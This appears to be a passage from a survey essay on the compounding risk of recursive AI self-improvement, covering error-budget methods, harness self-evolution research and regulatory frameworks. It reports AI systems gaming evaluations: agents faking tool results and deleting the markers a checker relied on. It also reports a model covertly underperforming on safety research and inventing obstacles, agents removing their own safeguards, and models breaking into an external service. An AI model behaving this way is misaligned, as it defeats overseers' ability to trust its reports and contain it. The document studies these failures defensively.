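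A proof of safety is weakest in its specification, which can be adequate for one version of an AI and inadequate for a later one. For example, a rule that lists every channel through which data can leave a computer might be complete for today's model, but a more capable successor could learn to send signals by varying how much electricity the computer uses. The successor would meet the specification and the proof would be valid, but the data would still get out. Each large increase in ability therefore adds new doubt about the specification, even if every proof is perfect.

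### Minimising the probability of failure

Hibbard thinks designers should accept that certainty is impossible, and should estimate and try to minimise the probability that an AI violates their intentions as it changes. His proposed agent at first only observes the world while other, safer agents act. Its designers then force it to try various improvements to itself so it can learn their effects. It may choose its own actions only after the estimated errors in its model of the world fall below a limit the designers set in advance.

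In Hibbard's proposal, the agent can't directly choose to rewrite its core program. It can use more hardware or faster algorithms, and the program includes tools to check that these work as intended, by proof or by tests on a sample of inputs. Hibbard concedes that the agent could still change itself indirectly, for example by building another agent that operates on it, so he tries to remove its motive for doing that. He also warns that his proposal is complicated and probably contains errors.

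He argues against relying on proof because any claim about the world depends on assumed probabilities, including the probability that the agent's own memory is reliable. He concludes that a proof about the agent's environment is no more reliable than a statistical calculation. He is right that such a proof can't reduce the real risk to zero, but it can leave much less doubt than a statistical estimate. A test on a sample of 1,000 inputs can't rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000, while a proof covers every input and leaves only the doubt about its assumptions. For a small guard that does one simple job, that doubt may be as low as one in 10,000. Nobody yet knows how to write such a proof for a large neural network that acts in the open world, so a statistical estimate is the best a developer can offer.

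## How risk adds up over repeated self-modification

A developer who judges each change to a system by a statistical estimate accepts some chance of error every time. A self-improving system may change itself thousands or millions of times, so a risk that looks negligible for one change can be large for the whole series.

### The compounding formula

Let *p*₁ be the probability that the first change causes an irrecoverable failure, *p*₂ the probability that the second one does, and so on. If the changes are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without a failure is

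(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

Yudkowsky and colleagues imagined a million code changes in a row. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of no failure is 0.999999 to the millionth power, or about 37%. Raising that to 99% would require a risk per change of about one in 100 million. Keeping the total risk below Compton's supposed limit of three in a million would require a risk per change of about one in 330 billion.

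When the risks are small, the approximation behind the 3/*n* limit turns this product into a sum, and the chance of no failure is roughly

e^−(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ)

The chance of survival therefore shrinks to zero if the sum of the risks grows without limit as the changes continue. If the sum stays below some finite total and no single change is certain to fail, the chance of survival always stays above some fixed positive value.

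| Risk of the *k*-th change | No failure in 1,000 changes | No failure in a million changes | No failure ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one in a million | 99.9% | 37% | 0% |
| 1% divided by *k* | 92.8% | 86.6% | 0% |
| 1% divided by *k*² | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| 1% at first, then halving each time | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |

The second row shows that eventual failure can be certain even when the risk from each change keeps falling. The millionth change carries a risk of only one in 100 million, but the sum of the risks still grows without limit. Failure may take a very long time, however. In this example, the chance of survival would fall to a half only after about 10³⁰ changes.

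The claim that any fixed failure rate eventually means catastrophe is correct if the series of changes never stops. In a finite series, the total risk depends on the number of changes. For example, ten thousand changes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, carry a total risk of about 1%.

The formula also needs a definition of a "change". Splitting one rewrite into ten smaller edits doesn't make it ten times as dangerous, and a failure rate measured on small edits to a program doesn't apply to training a new model.

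### When changes depend on one another

Real changes to a system are rarely independent, because each one builds on the last. Suppose again that each of a million changes has a one-in-a-million chance of failure. If the failures are independent, the chance of survival is 37%. If they all share one cause, so that either every change fails or none does, it is 99.9999%. If exactly one change is bound to fail and nobody knows which, it is zero. The total risk therefore can't be estimated well from the risk per change unless we know how the failures are related.

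Uncertainty about the failure rate is a common form of dependence. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that the process of making changes has no dangerous flaw, and a 10% chance that it has a flaw that gives each change a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing. The average risk per change is still one in a million, but the chance of surviving a million changes is now about 90%. Nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the flaw exists, as with a program that may have no faults at all.

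Changes that are harmless separately can also cause harm in combination. For example, one update might let an AI agent save notes for later, and another might make it follow instructions it finds there. An attacker who can get text into the notes can then control the agent. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) deals with such failures in an agent's *harness*, the prompts, code and tools around its language model. It argues that treating each update as an indivisible unit hides which of its lasting effects matter for later safety.

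The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of changes. A thousand changes form 499,500 pairs. If each pair independently has a one-in-a-million chance of combining dangerously, the chance of at least one dangerous pair is about 39%. If each change had the same chance of being dangerous on its own, the chance of at least one dangerous change would be only about 0.1%.

### A budget for wrong decisions

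Statisticians can limit total error without assuming independence. They fix an *error budget*, the total permitted probability of error, and divide it among the separate decisions. Wu, Yin and colleagues apply this to self-modification in *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025, revised 2026). Their system accepts statistical evidence that a change is worthwhile, whereas the original Gödel machine required a proof before changing itself.

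Their system compares a proposed version with the current one on an average score between 0 and 1, such as the share of tasks completed. A wrong acceptance means adopting a version whose true average is no higher than the current one's. The system first freezes both versions and sets aside part of the error budget for this decision. It then runs both on the same freshly drawn tasks and records the difference in their scores on each task.

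The acceptance test works like a series of bets. The operator starts with one dollar and, before each task, bets a fixed fraction of the money that the new version will do better. If the fraction is a fifth, a clear win multiplies the money by 1.2 and a clear loss multiplies it by 0.8. If the new version is no better, the money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 40 dollars is at most 1 in 40. An operator who accepts the new version only when the money reaches 40 dollars therefore has at most a 2.5% chance of accepting one that is no better. Checking the total after every task does not raise this chance. Wu and colleagues usually spread the money over several betting fractions, since no single fraction suits both large and small improvements.

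If δ is the total budget, the *k*-th attempt can have

α*ₖ* = δ / (*k* × (*k* + 1))

If the *k*th attempt gets a share δ/(*k*(*k* + 1)) of the total risk budget δ, the shares never add up to more than δ, because 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) equals 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1), and in the sum each subtracted term cancels the next one added. With a total budget of 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the thousandth about one in 20 million, and each attempt uses up its share even if it is rejected.

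The theorem states that the probability of ever making a wrong acceptance is at most δ, however many attempts there are. The proof is short. If the *k*-th proposal is no improvement, the test accepts it with a probability of at most α*ₖ*. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, which statisticians call the union bound. So

P(any wrong acceptance) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ

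The union bound holds whether or not the events are independent, so each proposal can build on earlier ones as long as every test is valid given everything that happened before it. If the scoring method stays the same throughout, there is also at least a 1 − δ chance that the system's true average score never falls.

### What the evidence costs

A smaller share of the budget requires stronger evidence. In the betting test, the first attempt could pass after 21 clear wins in a row, while the thousandth would need 93. Wu and colleagues also give a formula for a simpler test with a fixed number of tasks. If the true improvement is μ and the operator wants to detect it with a probability of 1 − β, it is enough to use more than

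(2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α*ₖ*) + √ln(1/β))²

tasks. Take an improvement of two percentage points, a 90% chance of detecting it and a total budget of 5%. The first attempt needs about 59,000 tasks and the thousandth about 158,000, or 2.7 times as many. Even the millionth needs only 4.2 times as many as the first.

The number of tasks required depends far more on the size of the improvement, μ, than on the total risk budget. It grows with the square of 1/μ, so if improvements shrink from two percentage points to a fifth of a point, every attempt needs 100 times as many tasks. Cutting the total budget from 5% to three in a million would raise the first attempt's requirement only from 59,000 tasks to 134,000.

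Wu and colleagues tried the method on a small numerical problem where they could calculate the right answer. A program estimated the area under 36 curves, and each change adjusted how finely it divided them. They simulated 2,000 series of 40 rounds under several acceptance rules. With a quick check on eight tasks and no further test, 76.5% of the series accepted at least one change that didn't improve the program, compared with none under the error budget. The program's final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but it took about nine times as many evaluations.

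The experiment doesn't show that dividing the budget was necessary. Testing each change at the usual 5% level also led to no errors, reached nearly the same success rate and needed slightly fewer evaluations. When Wu and colleagues required more accurate answers from the program, even the quick check led to no errors.

In simulations with noisier evidence, the budget did reduce the share of series containing a wrong acceptance, from 3.35–3.95% under the ordinary test to 0.15–0.2%. But nearly all the wrong acceptances it prevented were of changes with no effect, and it also blocked useful changes. In one setting with small improvements, it accepted an average of 0.32 helpful changes per series, compared with 1.3 under the ordinary test, which is a lot to give up to avoid mostly harmless changes.

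They also ran the method on a real image classifier. The first proposal, a version with further training, got 3,941 images right that the old version got wrong, and got 954 wrong that the old version got right, so the system adopted it. The second proposal had scored 0.4 points higher in development, but in the test it corrected 401 of the current version's errors and made 405 new ones, so the system kept the current version. This shows the procedure can run from start to finish, though two decisions are far too few to check its error rate.

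Wu and colleagues prove that if each attempt can use only a fixed amount of fresh evidence of the kind in their simulations, the system will accept only finitely many changes. The standard of proof keeps rising while the amount of evidence per attempt stays the same, so the system eventually stops changing. An operator who wants improvement to continue has to collect more and more evidence per attempt.

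### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem limits the chance of adopting a change that fails to improve one declared average score, but a change can improve that average and still cause a catastrophe. Suppose a change raises the score from 0.80 to 0.82 but makes the system do something disastrous on one task in a million. Even if the disaster scores zero, it lowers the average by less than 0.000001. The change would correctly pass the test, because the average did improve.

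Wu and colleagues state that their result doesn't bound catastrophic losses. It also doesn't cover any harm that the score omits. A coding score, for example, doesn't measure whether a version stays inside its sandbox, so a version that solves more problems by breaking out would count as an improvement. An operator could declare a safety score instead, but demonstrating a very low failure rate would then require impractically long tests without a failure.

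The guarantee also needs a verifier that the system can't alter. Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, the test data and the record of how much of the budget has been used in a protected layer, while letting the system rewrite much of the rest of itself. Changing that layer requires a separate argument, since a certificate issued under the old rules can't justify new ones.

### Medical software and slow decline

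Medical regulators faced a version of this problem earlier. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved AI software only if it stayed fixed afterward, and in 2019 it proposed letting manufacturers update their software under rules agreed in advance. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied what such rules might allow.

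The main worry was *bio-creep*, a gradual decline through updates that each look acceptable. One simulation tracked the share of sick patients the software detected and the share of healthy patients it cleared. The rule let an update be up to five points worse on one measure if it was better on the other. Each update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, with the measures alternating. When the rule compared updates only with the latest approved version, both measures fell from about 79% to 72%. When it compared them with every earlier approved version and kept to an error budget, both stayed at about 78%.

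Feng and colleagues apply their budget to a moving window of time because a lifetime budget would leave too little for later updates. Once a test drops out of the window, its share of the budget becomes available again. In their simulations, the limit was an average of 0.2 bad approvals per window of about 15 updates. The rule would permit about two bad approvals over ten windows, and the total could grow indefinitely. This amounts to a constant failure rate, which may suit software that hospitals can withdraw but can't limit the lifetime chance of an irrecoverable failure.

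They conclude that no automatic rule they studied could control errors indefinitely without losing much of the benefit of updates. They suggest a full review by human experts every couple of years, with the automatic rule used in between.

Their method also assumes that conditions stay fairly stable. In a simulation where the better version kept changing, the updated software finished at about 63% on both measures, while software that was never updated finished at 77%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes more generally that error budgets for repeated tests control the error rate only if the data follow the same pattern throughout.

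### Two frameworks from 2026

A self-improving agent can violate that assumption on its own, because its changes affect the data people use to judge it. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, describes SEA, a design that tries to correct for this. SEA keeps the underlying language model fixed and lets the agent change only its harness and a small component that steers the model. Its test for harness changes builds on Wu and colleagues' test, but subtracts a penalty for how much a change shifts the results. Calculating the penalty requires knowing a sensitivity figure in advance.

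Each statistical component of SEA comes from published work, but Sengupta says nobody has proved the combination safe. SEA's rule can accept a change whose guaranteed effect is slightly negative, within a set tolerance. This could permit the slow decline that Feng and colleagues found. Of 52 programming tasks, SEA helped one strong model solve four more and another solve five more. But Sengupta left the test for harness changes out of those runs because it took too long, so the gains are not evidence that the test works.

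In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look separately at the tasks an agent failed before a change and the ones it completed. Suppose an agent fails 20% of its tasks, and a proposed change could shift its average score on the other 80% by up to five points in either direction. At worst, this shift lowers the overall score by 0.8 × 5 = 4 points. The change is then sure to help only if it raises the average score on the failed tasks by more than 20 points, which adds more than 4 points overall. Their rule accepts a change when the evidence supports such a gain after allowing for measurement error.

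The guaranteed gains provably add up over a run, with a limited total chance of error, but they have a ceiling. For example, a rule that always assumes a four-point loss can't approve any change once the agent's average is above 96%, because less than four points of improvement remain. Measuring each change's actual losses raises the ceiling. In the worst case, though, the amount of evaluation needed still grows at least in proportion to 1/*u*, where *u* is the distance from a perfect score.

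In their experiment, a cautious rule accepted only two of the 288 changes that agents proposed to a harness for data-science problems. On a later and more thorough evaluation, about a third of the 288 appeared to meet the target, and fresh runs confirmed that one of the rejected changes was a real improvement. Like the guarantee of Wu and colleagues, the rule's guarantee covers average performance, so giving up that progress would provide little protection against a rare disaster.

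### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system that changes its own code with much weaker checks. It started as a simple coding agent with a fixed language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each round, the system picked an agent from its archive, had it study its own failures and let it write one new feature into its code. The new agent joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code. Better agents were more likely to be picked, but even poor ones could be.

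After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. A version in which the original agent wrote all the changes soon stopped making much progress, so self-improvement contributed to the gains.

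The gains probably came from more than fitting the test. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used in that run. When both agents used a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench sample and the improved one solved 59.5%.

The individual steps are much less certain. Zhang and colleagues tested most agents on 60 tasks or fewer and the strongest on 200. With 200 tasks, chance alone can move a score near 50% by about seven points either way. A rise from 20% to 50% is far outside that range, but the system could not have reliably recognised a two-point improvement. Under Wu and colleagues' formula, doing so would take tens of thousands of comparisons.

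Some of the useful steps also looked like failures at the time. In the line of agents that led to the best one, the score twice dropped from parent to child before recovering. A rule that deleted every agent that scored below its parent could have cut off this progress. A developer can keep such agents in a sealed archive for further experiments, which are safe only as long as the agents stay contained, and still apply a strict test before putting any of them to work.

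The machine also gamed an evaluation. Claude sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool command and its result instead of using the tool, in one case reporting that all its tests had passed when it had run none. Zhang and colleagues set the machine to fix this. They added markers to the log whenever a tool really ran, and a hidden program checked the model's own text for those markers, which would suggest it had imitated a tool's output. One agent reduced the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. A later agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the program looked for.

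Gaming was less common when the agents could not see the checking program, but they could still change the evidence it relied on. That evidence therefore needs protection as well as the program itself. An error budget would not have helped here, because the gamed score really was higher.

Zhang and colleagues ran everything in sandboxes with time limits, kept a record of each change and found no sign of malicious behaviour. They discovered the trick because a person could inspect an agent whose result was suspiciously perfect. Such inspection becomes harder as changes grow more numerous and complicated.

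### Who checks the successor?

Most current designs place the checks outside the system's reach. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) warns that an agent may remove safety restrictions written into its own harness. It therefore puts all its safeguards, including sandboxes and a scan for cheating, in parts the agent can't modify. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes a system that permits some edits to the evaluator, but only when the evaluator's results differ from those in the real world. The paper still holds that changes to what counts as correct need different rules from changes to an agent's guidance.

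A fixed verifier can calculate a score or check a proof, but it can't read a million lines of new code and judge whether the successor is safe, and people may not have time to. AI systems are likely to do more of this review, and some evidence suggests they can do it well. In Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat by other copies of the same model.

A flawed system may approve flawed successors. Suppose each new version has a 1% chance of a serious new flaw, and a sound version catches 99% of the flaws in the version after it. A flaw then goes uncaught about once in 10,000 generations, for a total risk of about 1% over 100 generations. If a flawed version approves any successor, checking gives no protection after the first missed flaw. An outside checker with the same 99% success rate could still catch the inherited flaw in the next generation, unless the reason it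 missed the flaw still applied.

An outside checker that never changes will eventually be much less capable than the systems it checks. If developers use those same systems to upgrade it, it may acquire their flaws. Developers could alternate between models from different companies, or test each checker by planting flaws for it to find. Such tests measure how often the checker detects flaws, but only the kinds that people know how to plant.

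A checker might also do poor work without admitting it. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its model GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded parts of coding tasks when the instructions presented them as safety research, and about 16% when the instructions presented matching tasks as AI capabilities research. Staff had seen the model drop working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI's monitors missed most of this. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown almost no such difference between the two kinds of task.

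In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Salib (2024) argues that a capable AI would have its own reasons to be careful. It can't be sure that a more powerful successor will share its goals, just as people can't be sure that the AI they build will share theirs. In Salib's example, an AI that learned to value making paper clips by bending metal would consider it a dangerous failure if its successor preferred to cast them. Salib expects AI systems to recognise this danger before they can solve it, and to prefer to pause self-improvement at roughly human level.

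If that is right, some AI systems might check their successors very thoroughly. But they would be checking for their own goals, and a successor that shares a flawed system's goals is also flawed. Salib also considers it highly dangerous for an AI to learn early how to align its successors, because it could then improve itself without pausing. In 2026, AI systems already help build their successors, but they do so on people's instructions, so this is weak evidence of what they would choose.

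### Could the risk of each change keep falling?

The best argument against inevitable failure is that self-improvement may also make the system safer. A more capable system could write better tests, prove more about its code and notice mistakes that its predecessor missed. If the first modification carried a 1% risk of failure and each later one carried 10% less risk than the one before, the total risk would never exceed 10%, however many modifications followed.

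Some evidence suggests that AI can improve safeguards. *SHE* (2026) uses language models to revise an agent's safety harness after they study records of its behaviour. The method improved the starting harness with several different models as revisers, so the result did not depend on one especially powerful model. Applied to two other safety frameworks, it could reduce successful attacks, but some updates made the agents less safe in ordinary use or less useful under attack. Zhang and colleagues also suggest directing self-improvement at safety, and their attempt produced both a partial solution and a gamed one.

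Better safeguards lower the total risk only if they improve faster than the systems become harder to contain. A successor that is twice as good at finding flaws may also be twice as good at exploiting or hiding them. The risk per version could also stop falling. Suppose it drops by 10% with each version but never below one in 100,000, perhaps because of a hardware fault or a mistake in the specification that no version corrects. Over 100,000 versions, that remaining risk reduces the chance of survival to about 37% of what it would otherwise be. An operator would then have to stop after a limited number of versions or remove the remaining cause.

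Testing alone can't show whether the risk is falling fast enough. Supporting a claim that a version's failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure. If the claimed rate halves with every version, the number of trials has to double each time. The tenth successor would need about 307,000 clean trials and the twentieth about 315 million, all before the next version replaced it. A developer who expects the risk to keep halving therefore needs other evidence, such as a proof about a guard that stays the same while the AI behind it changes.

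## What laws, companies and campaigners ask of self-improving AI

None of the main laws or company frameworks for advanced AI sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. Existing and proposed rules fall into four kinds.

| Kind of rule | What someone has to show | Who judges it | If they can't show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical risk target | The risk is below a stated figure | A regulator or customer | No approval (no major AI rule works this way yet) |
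| Capability threshold | The model lacks a dangerous ability, or its safeguards are strong enough for it | Usually the company | More safeguards, or a halt |
| Written argument | The remaining risk is acceptable | The company, sometimes with outside reviewers or a regulator | More safeguards, delay or public criticism |
| Prohibition | Nobody is doing the forbidden thing | Inspectors or courts | Penalties or a forced shutdown |

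### Two laws without a probability

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, comes closest to a risk target because it puts figures on the harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers incidents in which a model evades its developer's control. A one-in-a-hundred chance of such harm would surely be material, but the law leaves unclear whether a one-in-a-million chance would be.

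The largest developers must publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for dangerous abilities and how they manage the risk from models they use only internally. The provision on internal use matters most for self-improvement, which happens inside a company before there is any product to regulate. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, including any failure to follow the developer's own framework. A precise promise therefore exposes a company to much more legal risk than a vague one.

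The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For each major risk, including loss of control, signatories define tiers based mainly on what a model can do. They then explain in writing why the risk at a given tier is acceptable, allow a safety margin, and decide on that basis whether to continue developing or selling the model. They must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but can do so in words rather than numbers. The European Commission's AI Office reviews the result, and the act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

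Companies can keep their legal promises separate from their voluntary ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control, but none for self-improvement. That category is in the company's older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements, so the company might cross its own line on self-improvement without breaking any law.

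### Lines that companies draw for themselves

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI won't release a model that reaches High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development.

OpenAI rates a model High for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. A model reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. Either an agent that outperforms human research scientists or several months of producing new generations of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 would be a sign of this. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified safeguards adequate for that level.

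OpenAI calls the fivefold speed-up a lagging indicator. Three months at five times the 2024 pace would bring 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace before anyone could confirm that the model had crossed the threshold. METR's central estimate for Anthropic, 1.9 times the earlier rate, is well below fivefold, although it is based on a different measure and a different company.

The sign that should come earlier is harder to measure. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework doesn't explain how a superhuman research scientist would differ from today's models, which already beat people at some narrow research tasks. The framework also never defines the safeguards that would end a halt. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, outside groups had tested the model for biological and cyber risks, but none had tested it for self-improvement. OpenAI itself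 would therefore decide whether it had crossed the line and what would allow it to resume work.

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, people disagreed about whether the models had reached the company's Critical threshold. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this wasn't Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how its threshold worked. Fortune also reported a narrower reading, under which the models might have had to find a more severe flaw, such as one that gives deep control of a computer's operating system. OpenAI had published the threshold in advance, but both readings fit it, so the answer depended on who interpreted it.

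OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber abilities, after rating earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. This is a stricter way to apply a threshold, because the company has to act unless it can show that the ability is absent. It is also more sensible because, as Caputo and colleagues point out, tests reveal only the least a model can do. A model that fails a test may pass with better tools or more attempts.

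The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds at which a model could greatly speed up AI research or automate it. Once a model reaches one, the company prepares a detailed written case for large-scale internal use as well as for public release. The case argues that the company has reduced the risk to a manageable level, but the framework doesn't define "manageable" numerically.

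### What "low" commits a company to

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, relies mainly on written arguments. The company publishes a safety roadmap and regular Risk Reports. A separate part of the policy contains Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary.

The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the February rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new policy's basic principle is flexibility. GovAI is more favourable in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave commitments in its policy that it won't follow. But it also notes that the reports still depend largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose about itself.

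These reports give their conclusions in words such as "low", which people can read very differently. In 1951, American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent of the CIA asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Aviation regulators avoid this ambiguity by tying the phrase "extremely improbable" to their one-in-a-billion limit.

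Without a definition, "low" doesn't limit the risk. Suppose a company publishes two reports a year for ten years, and each rates the risk of a catastrophe over the next six months as low. If low means 1%, the chance of a catastrophe within the decade is about 18%. If it means one in 100,000, the chance is about one in 5,000. The risk could also rise tenfold between two reports without changing the rating. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it would be hard to prove in court that an undefined "low" was false.

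With the rating, Anthropic does commit to publishing its reasons, which METR could then examine and partly dispute. Anthropic says that since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. These commitments are about procedure, and to commit to a level of risk, the company would have to give a range for "low", state the period it covers and specify what it would do if the rating rose.

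According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI stopped distinguishing between "low" and "medium" risk in April 2025. It now decides only whether a risk is High or Critical. This avoids arguments over ratings that trigger no action, but outsiders can no longer see a risk rise from low to medium.

### The calls of September 2026

On September 21, the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed by 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission. The signatories wrote that AI must remain under human control. They asked companies for independent evaluation and mandatory testing before release, and asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also proposed exploring an international institution that could verify compliance and bring states together "when capability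 thresholds are crossed".

The leaders' phrase "must remain under human control" reads like a zero-failure standard, but the measures they ask for amount to a capability threshold that triggers a meeting. The leaders give no probability and don't mention self-improvement. Two days later, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio went further at the UN Security Council and called for licences for the most advanced AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Under a licence, a developer has to convince a regulator before it goes ahead.

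AI Safety Connect and two other campaign groups issued the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) on September 24, urging governments to limit self-improvement "until it can be done safely". The signatories want governments to turn the companies' existing thresholds into a common one that independent experts verify. They also want an authority that can make developers show that their most capable systems meet safety requirements, including those used only internally. Auditors would choose what to test and publish their findings. The signatories include CARMA, which adapted probabilistic risk assessment for AI, and Steve Omohundro, who helped propose AI with provable properties.

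The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, also signed. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement*, its policy director, Brakel (2026), asked countries to press companies to limit the practice at once, until researchers have worked out how to make it safe. He opposed any law that would shield the companies from liability and wanted more investment in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China.

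Both groups ask for a temporary prohibition, but neither gives a test for ending it. "Safely" could mean either a zero-failure standard or a risk target.

In October, an attempt to write such a test made little progress. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes it in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026). At an event run by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, he joined a group asked to list specific, achievable conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement. One person declined because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to making sure that the AI wouldn't send out space probes and take over most of the universe.

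Conitzer thinks the conditions varied so much because people were imagining different outcomes. Some expected a much stronger version of today's AI, which would mostly act through computers. Others expected AI that runs factories and builds new ones. A third possibility is AI that understands the world in ways people can't follow, so they couldn't give it useful feedback. Better cybersecurity might be enough in the first case but would do little in the third.

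The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, is trying to agree on thresholds for self-improving AI before they are needed. It started the work in August with an $875,000 grant, in partnership with the Future of Life Institute. The institute's *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. The institute expects self-improvement to build up gradually, through better models, tools and ways of connecting agents. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, its research director, Krystal Jackson, asks how to tell self-improvement apart from routine AI development and which configurations need stronger safeguards.

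Assessing configurations is better than assessing only models, because the same model is more dangerous when it can start its own training runs. The approach implies a series of capability thresholds with increasingly strong responses, and the highest threshold could trigger a prohibition.

### Rates for some failures, bans on others

A mixed rule sets maximum rates for recoverable failures and forbids actions that could cause irrecoverable ones. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already applies something similar when an operator wants to change a plant's licensed design. Under its Regulatory Guide 1.174, the altered plant should normally still meet existing regulations and keep several layers of protection, whatever the calculated risk. The change should also add very little risk, and the NRC doesn't normally consider one that raises the rate of core damage by more than one in 100,000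 per year.

An operator therefore can't justify removing the containment building by calculating that accidents are rare. Under the guide, operators should also track the combined effect of their changes. A hundred changes that each raised the yearly chance of core damage by one in a million would together raise it by one in 10,000, which is the NRC's goal for the total.

For a self-improving AI, a regulator might allow one unauthorised login per million tasks if operators can detect and reverse it. The regulator might also forbid any AI system to edit the program that checks its successor, turn off its own activity logs or run a successor outside the containment boundary. The ban has to apply to actions, because an engineer has no way to check in advance that a system will "cause no irrecoverable harm". An inspector can, however, use access records to find out whether a system is able to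 edit the program that checks its successor.

The case for using both standards is that they suit different failures. A company can count minor failures and show that it meets a target rate, while a ban on particular actions works where nobody can measure a failure rate. General safety guidance already combines the two. Ziosi and colleagues describe an international safety guide that has engineers set both absolute goals, such as "no single failure shall cause loss of life", and criteria for how much risk is acceptable.

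A more detailed proposal came from China in July. *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), an Economic Observer article republished by Huxiu, sorts AI research into five levels.

| Level | What the AI does | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary help with research | No extra limits |
| 2 | Optimises towards a fixed goal | Isolation and activity logs |
| 3 | Forms hypotheses and changes its own structure | Limits on resources and permissions, outside testing |
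| 4 | Does most of the research process | Special licence and continuous audits |
| 5 | Full recursive self-improvement | No unsupervised development, joint international assessment of every experiment |

The article criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for regulating what models can do without breaking up the loop by which models improve themselves. It recommends separating the stages of that loop so that no system both proposes a change and judges it, requiring human approval for every major change, and making developers carry liability insurance that matches the level of their research.

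It is hard to decide which level a real system has reached. If "most of the research process" means work that AI leads, Anthropic was below level 4 in August and needed no licence, because Claude led about 26% of the work. If it includes collaboration, which covered more than 90% of the work, the company had already passed the level 4 threshold.

Human approval may also become a weaker check than it seems. Conitzer compares it to a judge's bail decision after an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, engineers would find it even harder to overrule a superhuman AI's advice about its successor.

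Sorting actions into recoverable and irrecoverable also brings back the error rate that the ban was meant to avoid. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 changes, 10 of which could be irrecoverable, and reviewers misjudge 5% of each kind. They would forbid about 50 harmless changes and let through an average of 0.5 dangerous ones. Suppose more cautious reviewers missed only 1% of the dangerous changes but forbade 30% of the harmless ones. They would forbid about 300 harmless changes and let through an average of 0.1 dangerous ones. A company that loses 300 useful changes has a strong reason to classify doubtful ones as recoverable, so someone outside the company should do the sorting.

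### When rivals don't accept the standard

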